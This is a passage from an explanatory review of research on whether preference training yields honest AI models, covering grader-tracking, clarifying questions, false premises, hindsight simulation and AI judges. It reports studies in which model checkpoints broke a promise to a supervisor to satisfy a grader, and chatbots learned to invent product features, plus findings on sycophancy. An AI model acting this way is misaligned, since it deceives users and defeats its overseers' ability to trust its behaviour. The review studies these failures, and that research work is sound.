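The second theorem shows that the risk remains even if developers train only on questions that evaluators can answer perfectly. During this training, a system that reports its beliefs and a system that predicts the evaluator's verdicts give the same answers and receive the same rewards. They differ only on later questions that the evaluator would get wrong. If the training method does not favor any of the capable systems that do equally well in training, it may produce either of these two.

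Despite the paper's title, the second theorem shows only that honesty is not guaranteed. It does not give the probability that training will produce a simulator. Real training methods may favour one kind of system over the other, for instance because it is simpler to learn. The result also covers only training that depends solely on behaviour, so it might not apply to methods that examine a system's internal workings.

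The most important assumption is that the system and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers to exactly one of them. When a developer asks the subscription assistant whether the customer still uses the software, the assistant's model of the world must contain that fact. If the assistant tracks only invoices and login dates, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues set aside both this difficulty and the possibility that the evaluator reasons from a mistaken picture of the world. These simplifications make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, but the risk remains.

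The results are also less directly applicable because the theorems assume a "robustly capable" system, which chooses the best possible policy under every change to its environment that the theorem covers. No real system does this, and a weaker one may not model its evaluator well enough to learn her mistakes. The first theorem also requires that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward.

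### Testing whether models follow the grader

It is hard to test whether real training produces systems that track their graders, because such a system behaves well whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) approaches the question by changing what models believe about the grader, which here means the automated process that scores their outputs. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

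The researchers wrote two sets of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and compared the copies' code. If the style matches the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'. Early trials that described only one party's preference were misleading, because models inferred that everybody else shared it.

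To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law over the run. Their preferences among the other three parties changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

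Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also wrote documents about honesty. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished by any means. In the test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

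| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late model recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments, reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its promise, and used the tool. The pattern was similar in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. Ordinary safety tests can therefore mislead. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the late model was more honest than the early one, when it was mostly more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted.

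Training models to exploit their graders had a similar effect. On the list-building test, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. The average shift for Kimi K2.5 rose from 2 points to 15.

The fictional documents may have affected the models in unintended ways. Both sets made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. They also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed or remembered the documents better, and concluded that this did not explain the trend.

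The experiment measured unreleased checkpoints without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that the public used. The documents also involved an automated code grader. Someone would have to run the same comparison with human evaluators in the documents to find out whether training on preference labels makes models equally sensitive to what those evaluators want.

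## Answers that question the task

A candidate set can include replies that question the request. Suppose the developers of the subscription assistant add the reply "Do you still use this software?" If evaluators preferred it to a finished email, training on ordinary preference labels would lead the assistant to question similar requests.

Whether evaluators can recognise a good challenge depends on what is wrong with the request. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) uses "How old is the king of France?", which rests on a false premise. The subscription request is clear and has no false premise, but the customer needs something other than what they asked for.

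| Request | Useful challenge | What an evaluator needs in order to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| "Who played Annie?" | "Which version do you mean?" | A view of the answer that the question leads to |
| "How old is the king of France?" | "France has no king." | A public fact, and time to check it |
| "Write an email renewing my subscription" | "Do you still use this software?" | Facts about this customer, or about how often such requests are mistakes |

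### Judging a question by where it leads

Ordinary labels judge only the assistant's next turn, when a clarifying question has delivered nothing yet and a direct answer looks complete. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that evaluators therefore favour answers that presume one meaning. They propose "double-turn" labels:

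1. The evaluator reads a request, a direct answer and several clarifying questions.
2. She replies to each question according to what she meant.
3. The model uses each reply to produce a final answer.
4. She judges the original candidates by whether they led to the answer she wanted.

Several evaluators do this for the same request, and the candidate that satisfies the most of them wins. Ties go to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

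Suppose three people ask who played Annie, each meaning a different version. A direct answer naming the 1982 actress satisfies one of them. Asking "Which version do you mean?" satisfies all three if the model can then answer correctly for each version, so the question is labelled as the better response. If the model can answer correctly only for the 1982 version, the question also satisfies just one person, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie. The label therefore depends on whether the model can answer correctly after the user clarifies, as well as on whether the request is ambiguous.

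Zhang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. They took real search queries for which several annotators had supplied answers, and treated each distinct answer as the one a different user wanted. A language model replied to the clarifying questions on each user's behalf. The researchers trained three small models to ask questions, then trained them further on pairs of those questions. They labelled the pairs with the double-turn method in one version and, in another, with a published reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences.

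The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers that it found. The maximum is 100.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, without preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

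Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points, and single-turn labels barely helped two of the three models. Every candidate in this comparison was a question, so the result shows that single-turn scores are poor at separating useful questions from useless ones. It does not show whether evaluators prefer answers over questions.

Some of the gain probably has nothing to do with ambiguity. Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions also rose, from 31.0 without preference training to 38.3 with double-turn labels. The simulated user had access to the intended answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, a reply can still act as a hint.

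Deciding when to ask is a harder test. Models trained with the same method, but free to either ask or answer, asked in 56% to 61% of cases. The Llama 2 version matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% expected from asking equally often at random. It did better on a measure of whether it answered directly when the question was clear and its own answer was correct, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random asking.

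### Whether preference training discourages questions

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that preference labels discourage questions. The researchers studied three ways people check that they understand each other: clarifying, asking follow-up questions and acknowledging what the other person said. They trained a model first on example conversations and then on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels are synthetic. At intervals during training, they had it write the next turn in real emotional-support conversations. The longer the preference training lasted, the less the model agreed with human supporters about when to make each move, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. Training on example conversations had no such effect. Other models, which had learned from human feedback, showed a similar decline.

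In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of dispreferred ones. Answers containing a question were therefore preferred about 43% of the time, which is a mild bias, and the count includes every kind of question. Preference training also did not make clarifying questions rarer in the main experiment, where they made up 0.5% of the model's turns before training and 0.9% after, compared with 3% for people. The rate of follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%, and the model's timing matched people's less closely.

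*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that, in logs of real chats, assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. People playing the assistant in a comparison data set also clarified in 2% of turns, so the assistants' rate is not low in itself, though users had to correct the human assistants less often. The stronger evidence comes from a benchmark of 1,740 real requests, most of which the researchers' forecasting model had marked as likely to need a follow-up or correction. Models from 2024 and early 2025 behaved as the benchmark required on 96% of requests that needed no question, but on only 2% of those that did.

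Models may not ask for clarification even when they can tell that a request is ambiguous. Su and Cardie gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to classify the questions, most models correctly labelled around 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When answering the same questions, even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so the classification scores overstate how well they detect ambiguity. Su and Cardie attribute the failure to ask to training that rewards useful-looking answers, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

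### The cost of asking

Newer models still tend to guess. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on ambiguous requests, such as one about senior employees, where "senior" could refer to age, rank or the date they joined. A simulated user had a short list of what it meant by the request, and revealed an item only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. The table gives averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on general-knowledge questions. Irrelevant questions count for less early in a conversation, when more is still unclear.

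| Instruction to the model | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Turns | Conversations with none of these faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.9 | 31.8% |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 4.2 | 24.6% |
| Detailed advice drawn from earlier mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 39.5% |

When simply told to ask, the model made fewer wrong assumptions but asked more redundant questions, and its final accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5% to 59.8%. The detailed advice balanced these two errors better, although the researchers wrote it using conversations from the same benchmarks. Since every request was ambiguous, the test did not measure how often each instruction would lead the model to question a clear request. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also finds that accurate models can be poor at deciding when to ask.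 Llama 4 Scout, for instance, often worked out what the user meant but took too many turns.

Developers can also reward good questions directly. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), each training request comes with a list of what is missing from it. A model loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that covers nothing on the list, and gains between 0.8 and 1 for a question that covers at least one item. This removes any bias evaluators have against unfinished answers, but someone must first know what is missing and write it down.

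Answering questions also changes how people judge the responses that follow. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 participants an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing and installing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendations followed their answers. Each participant saw three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement. One response proposed waiting two weeks for a lock that had to be in place within a week.

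| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions were also more satisfied with the assistant. They accepted a faulty response 60% of the time when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% of the time when it was not. The experiment cannot separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation. Either effect could distort double-turn labels from real people, who might reward a question partly because answering it made them less critical. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program to compare each final answer with the one the simulated user wanted.

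### False premises

When a question has a false premise, the evidence an evaluator needs is public, but she may not know it. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked language models whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, a far-right German party, was not in favour of permanent border controls between EU countries. The AfD is in favour of them, but one model replied that many voters were angry about the party's position. An evaluator who did not know the party's policy might find that answer reasonable. The researchers could mark it wrong because the parties had stated their positions for an official voting-advice website. The researchers also considered expertise in politics and linguistics necessary for judging the replies.

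Existing preference labels seem to do little to reward challenging a user's premise. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference data sets. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem.

Models may learn to accept users' premises before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On statements loaded with assumptions, most of the models accepted the user's premise at a high rate before any training on instructions or preferences, and later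 stages changed this little. However, other models that had already had preference training wrote some of the example answers used in the instruction stage.

These results are compatible with *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. Whether that condition holds can depend on the model and the labels. For detecting a bad specification, the origin of the sycophancy matters less than the fact that preference training did not remove it.

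Training a model to challenge premises more often has its own cost, because most premises are true. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared methods for catching false presuppositions on four benchmarks. Methods that were better at correcting false presuppositions were generally worse on ordinary questions, because they also "corrected" true ones. The researchers scored responses from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores by how often each kind of question occurs. In a sample of 100 real chatbot questions, they found a false presupposition in 13, so the expected score was

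$$0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

where $V_F$ is the average score on questions with a false presupposition and $V_T$ the average on the rest. Answering directly, with no special check, came out best. A method that raised $V_F$ by the full 4 points would still lose overall if it lowered $V_T$ by more than 0.6.

Fact-checking was the weak step. On simple synthetic questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of false presuppositions but accepted only 76% of true ones. If 1,000 questions each contained one presupposition and 130 were false, a checker with those rates would make about 122 justified corrections and 206 mistaken ones. On questions about cancer, the same model accepted only 31% of true presuppositions.

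The ranking of methods depends on the weights. A sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 21%, and Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law. The formula also gives needless and missed corrections equal weight, though leaving a cancer patient with a dangerous misconception could be much worse than correcting one needlessly. Still, evaluators who rewarded every confident correction would face the same trade-off. They would have to check the facts themselves to prefer only the justified corrections.

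### A clear request for the wrong thing

Programmers call one version of this the XY problem, in which someone asks about an attempted solution, X, when the real problem is Y. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder stereo when the engine is rattling. It adds a confident but misleading suggestion to the tasks in six existing benchmarks, leaving the original tasks and their grading unchanged. In a customer-service task, for instance, the user might believe that upgrading to business class will solve a problem with a flight.

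All five models tested did worse on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was 46.7%, when Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on command-line tasks fell from 67.4 to 36.0. On the customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 89.2 to 79.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 85.6 to 53.8. The models often had the information they needed. In the customer-service tasks, their written reasoning contradicted the user in 92% of cases on average, but three Gemini models left the disagreement out of their replies in 23% to 34% of those cases. A general warning about misleading suggestions reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss on these tasks from 26.5% to 7.3%, but it hardly helped with fixing software bugs.

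XYEval provides the closest evidence on the subscription problem, but it tests an easier version. Its users described the real task as well as the bad idea, whereas our customer mentions only the renewal. Graders such as software tests judged success, so the results do not show whether evaluators would have preferred an answer that challenged the request. None of the experiments in this area had people choose between carrying out a clear request and questioning whether it is the right request.

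An evaluator could judge whether asking first is better without knowing that this particular customer has left. Suppose, as before, that the right email is worth 4 and the wrong one −3, and that nine in ten people who ask for a renewal want one. Sending a renewal to everyone is worth 3.3 on average. If asking first always leads to the right email, it is worth 4 minus the trouble of answering, so it is better whenever that trouble is less than 0.7. If only one request in a hundred is a mistake, the limit falls to 0.07, and asking may not be worthwhile.

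The evaluator therefore needs to know how often such requests are mistakes. The developers could tell her, but then they would already have found the fault they hoped her labels would reveal. They could also show evaluators the simulated consequences of each reply or interview customers about what they want, which would add information from outside the request.

Double-turn labels would not fill this gap by themselves. Zhang and colleagues built their simulated users from the different answers that annotators gave to a query. Annotators who read "write an email renewing my subscription" would all supply a renewal, so every simulated customer would want one. The email and the question would then satisfy everyone equally, and the tie would be broken in favor of the email. If one of ten simulated customers had left, the email would satisfy nine, the question could satisfy all ten, and the question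 would be preferred.

Evaluators could even favour a question that makes the outcome worse. If the assistant asks whether our customer would like a formal or a friendly email, her answer leads to a renewal email that suits her better, and an evaluator has good reason to reward the question. Judging by Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the customer may then be more satisfied with the email and less likely to notice that she should not send it.

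## Remedies that show evaluators more

The subscription evaluator judges an email before anyone has sent it. A year later, the customer's bank statement would show the evaluator the result, $200 spent on software nobody opened. Researchers have tried to make up for what evaluators don't know by simulating consequences, modelling what evaluators believe, giving them AI assistants and replacing them with AI judges, while keeping the preference label in all four cases.

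### Judging after the consequences

Double-turn labels let an evaluator see where a clarifying question leads. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, go further with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result.

Let $s$ be the state of the world when a conversation ends, such as whether a television in a shop has an 8K screen. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind at that point, and $EU(s,z)$ the total reward she can expect from then on. It depends on $z$ because the advice affects what she buys. Liang and colleagues define two values:

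$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Foresight value averages over the user's beliefs about the world, $b(s \mid z)$, while hindsight value averages over the predictions of a world model, which simulates outcomes from its own information $w$.

A shopper needs an 8K television, but the shop has none. A suitable television is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant tells the truth, she buys nothing, which is worth 0. If it claims that option C has an 8K screen and she is 90% sure this is right, the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so a label given at the end of the conversation will favour the lie. A world model with the correct product details gives the purchase a value of −1. Even a model that wrongly gives option C a 30% chance of being 8K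 gives the purchase a value of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, which is still below the 0 from telling the truth.

This works only if the assistant's answer cannot change the 30%. If the world model's prompt included the conversation, the assistant's lie could raise the estimate to 90% and be rewarded again. The conversation therefore has to be kept out of that prompt, so that it affects what the user buys but not how the purchase turns out.

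An independent world model can still be inaccurate. The assistant's claims cannot make it overrate option C, but if it already overrates refurbished televisions, training will lead the assistant to recommend them.

The simulation also has to run long enough. For example, a one-week simulation of a subscription would end before the bill arrived. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, stopping after $N$ steps can change the difference in value between two outcomes by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of rewards per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a range of 1, this maximum change is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

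### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing between three products. It could see each product's price and eight features, but the customers had to ask about the features. Each customer had one essential requirement. Utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer needed an 8K television and the two available cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

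All the training labels came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. It chose at the end of the conversation for ordinary RLHF, but for the hindsight version it was first shown whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The table gives results for one assistant, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

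| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Labels at the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight labels, outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight labels, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under ordinary training, satisfaction rose while utility fell, because the chatbot learned to claim features that products lacked. The smaller world model was less accurate, but utility still stayed positive with it. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Although the training covered only shopping, it also affected answers to general factual questions. On one test, a Llama-3-8B model's accuracy rose from 41% to 52% with hindsight labels and fell to 38% with ordinary ones.

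Afterwards, two hundred people took part as shoppers. Each used a chatbot trained with one of the two methods, rated it from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
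| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The purchases were imaginary and the researchers assigned the requirements, but the study is good evidence that people change their ratings when they learn the outcome.

The study doesn't show that hindsight labels from people would train a good chatbot. To check the AI labels, the researchers asked 30 people about each of 10 scenarios, and Llama's choice matched the majority's every time. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match all ten about one time in nine.

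This kind of hindsight leaves out how the options the user didn't choose would have turned out. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, preferably a cheap one. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot told her that only the $950 one met her requirement, so she bought it. The simulated outcome confirmed that its racks were adjustable but contained nothing about the cheaper machine, so the evaluator couldn't learn from it that the chatbot's claim was false.

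Hindsight restores the second of the four conditions for detection, that the evaluator can see the bad consequence. It doesn't add candidates to choose from, so an evaluator comparing our two renewal emails would see the same unwanted bill after each and still pick A. It also cannot help if she is told to judge the writing, or if the reward model receives no information that predicts who will be billed for unused software.

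Adding "Do you still use this software?" to the candidates gives the evaluator a contrast, but showing her one simulated future per label can still produce the wrong ranking. As before, suppose the right email is worth 4, the wrong one is worth −3, and one customer in ten has left. If having to answer the question reduces the value by 0.3, asking is worth 3.7 on average and sending a renewal is worth 3.3. For customers who are staying, though, the renewal is better by 0.3 and gets 57% of the labels. For those who have left, asking is better by 6.7 and gets almost all the labels. Overall, the renewal gets about 52% of the labels, so training would favour it. If the evaluator saw ten simulated customers at once, she could weigh the occasional large loss from a wrong renewal against the small nuisance of answering the question.

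### Modelling what the evaluator believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes correcting how the learner interprets the evaluator's feedback, rather than showing her more. For example, an evaluator might praise a robot hand hovering in front of a ball because she believes the hand is holding it. A learner that models this belief can infer that she values holding the ball, and train the robot to hold it.

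The earlier theory of partial observability represented her belief as a probability for every possible trajectory, which nobody could write down for a real task. Lang and Forré use features instead, such as "the code runs" or "the story is scary". Let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $i$ is present in trajectory $\xi$, $\epsilon_i(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present when she observes $o$, and $R_i$ how much she values it. The true return and her rating are then

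$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\,R_i, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,R_i$$

If the developers know $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, they can work out the values $R_i$ from her ratings and apply them to what really happened.

This example is adapted from the paper, with invented figures. An evaluator gives 3 to a working program without noticing its security hole. The learner has access to her belief that the program was sound, so it infers that working code is worth 3. Her rating contains no information about security holes, so a hole could still be worth −8 or +8. She then gives −5 to another working program whose hole is obvious. The learner can now infer that a hole lowers a program's value by 8, and it corrects her first rating to −5 even though she never noticed that program's hole.

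The ambiguity about what the evaluator wants therefore depends on how varied her beliefs are. Lang and Forré prove that it disappears if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features she believed were present in things she rated. With four independent features, this requires at least four suitably different ratings. Prior knowledge can replace some of them. In another of the paper's examples, developers know that a child dislikes moral lessons as much as the child likes scary stories, so three ratings are enough.

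For the subscription assistant, the evaluator would have to rate some emails for customers she knew had left. The learner could then apply the penalty for an unwanted renewal to customers whose history she never saw. This compensates for a failure of the second condition but makes the fourth harder to meet, because the learner must represent both what happened and what she thought had happened. It does not help with the third condition, because if she rates emails by their style, the method learns how much she values style.

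Nobody has a complete list of the features people use to judge behavior, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a capable language model instead. Their proposal assumes that a linear formula can translate those activations into the evaluator's concepts. Research on interpreting language models partly supports this assumption.

The harder requirement is a second version of the model that misses whatever the evaluator misses. This could be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable version from earlier in training. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A prompt may change the model's output without changing how it represents a program internally, and an earlier version may not miss the same things a person does.

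The main theory also assumes that evaluators give numbers, but ordinary preference labels are comparisons, which leave a constant undetermined. With raw activations as features, an error in that constant no longer shifts every trajectory's return equally, so it can change which behaviour scores highest.

In the simplest version, the evaluator's only problem is missing information, so developers do not need to model her misunderstandings. They can train the reward model on exactly what she saw, then use it to score the full record. For example, they could train it on the agent log she read, then add the hidden error messages when scoring. The paper has no experiments, so it is unknown whether the reward model would generalise correctly to the full record.

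### Critics and debaters

An assistant could instead point out what an evaluator has missed. In 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Developers would first train assistants on tasks that people can judge, then use those assistants to help people judge harder ones. For example, someone evaluating a novel written by an AI could use assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. The plan depends on it being easier to judge a result than to produce it, and a fault in one assistant can pass to the systems it helps to train.

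In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, and the researchers trained the model on people's ratings of its criticisms. For naturally occurring bugs in AI-written code, people preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, while catching about as many real bugs.

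Assistance can also mislead, as it did when Wen and colleagues' evaluators read a trained model's arguments for its own answers. Debate is meant to prevent this by adding an opponent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people were about 10 percentage points more accurate at judging claims about COVID-19 when they read two AI advisers arguing opposite sides instead of a single adviser. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that an AI assistant improved people's fact-checking, but that they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the evidence it had found.

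Discussion between people gives less consistent results. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study then measured how often the resulting preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
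|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion helped only where researchers were strongly confident, and the 68% figure is based on 65 comparisons. Transcripts suggest why the gains were limited. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A critic could help with both problems. But 44% of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work, or from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

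Critics and debaters mainly restore the second condition. Whether they also help with the third depends on the question they are asked. Two debaters arguing over which renewal email is better have no reason to mention that the customer may not need one. A critic asked what could go wrong with sending either email is much more likely to mention it.

### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge can read a customer's whole account history in seconds and compare hundreds of possible replies. It could therefore restore the first two conditions where time or money is the obstacle, but it may not recognise the better reply.

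Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by using Gemini 3 Flash to introduce small errors into answers to 500 difficult requests. In one example, the error removed the word "inactive" from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment explaining the fix and once without.

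User comments raised the share of faults fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%. But the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the revision made without the comment in 37.8% of cases and the one made with it in 27.2%; the rest were ties. A developer who relied on the judge would have concluded that the comments made the answers worse.

Some of those verdicts could be right, because both revisions often fixed the fault and the one made without the comment might be better in other ways. But in 205 cases only the revision made with the comment fixed the fault, and the judge preferred that revision 54.6% of the time. The judge could recognise the planted errors when nothing else differed, choosing the original answer over the faulty one in at least 96.6% of cases. Its failures came when the two answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without comments contained more changes of style, and Don-Yehiya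 and colleagues found that the judge was biased towards such changes.

They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. When only the revision made with the complaint seemed to have fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases if Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions and 54% if a smaller model did. These figures are less certain because a language model decided what counted as fixed, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults.

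The researchers had also removed complaints that applied to only one user, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later explains that it has to be vegan. This was sensible for their purpose, but such complaints are the most likely to reveal that a request left something out.

Gemini 3 Flash also judged pairs of revisions by the smaller model in which only one revision had fixed the fault. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the comment. Its weaknesses in fixing faults partly carried over to judging fixes, so a developer cannot count on a model to catch faults in others' work that it missed in its own.

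Baig and colleagues tested AI judges on a task with no planted errors to define the right answer. They kept 92 pairs of safety research proposals in which one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five and was strongly confident after discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, favoured it 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

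Each proposal answered a question, such as what research would help when defences that do well in tests fail against new attacks. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often ignored this. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications were based on how well the proposals answered it. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 was right on only about 4 of the 18.

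A judge that gives too much credit for doing the task as set would be poor at detecting bad specifications. It would probably rank a good renewal email above a reply asking whether the customer wants one.

The comparison with people is not entirely even, since the researchers could talk to one another and revise their scores. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. AI judges did somewhat better in *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected over 6,000 votes from 105 researchers on research proposals. For fourteen of the judges, agreement with the experts on overall quality ranged from 59.5% to 72.6%. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%.

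Both tests use experts' preferences as the correct answers and do not check which proposals led to better research. A judge that scored 100% would reproduce the experts' judgement, including any oversights they all shared.

### A harm that nobody thought of

Our customer's old account still holds her clients' bank details. She renewed it but never logs in, so she misses the security warnings, and eight months later someone steals the details. The developers had not considered data theft when they simulated bills and usage, modelled what evaluators believed about who had left, and told their critics and judges to look for errors in the emails.

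A hindsight simulation that reports only bills and usage will leave out the theft. A language model that describes the future freely might include it, but rarely. If thieves break into one in 200 abandoned accounts each year, and the simulation is accurate, there is a 95% chance that none of ten simulated futures will include a theft. Running thousands would help only if the world model includes such thefts at a realistic rate, which the developers would have had no reason to check.

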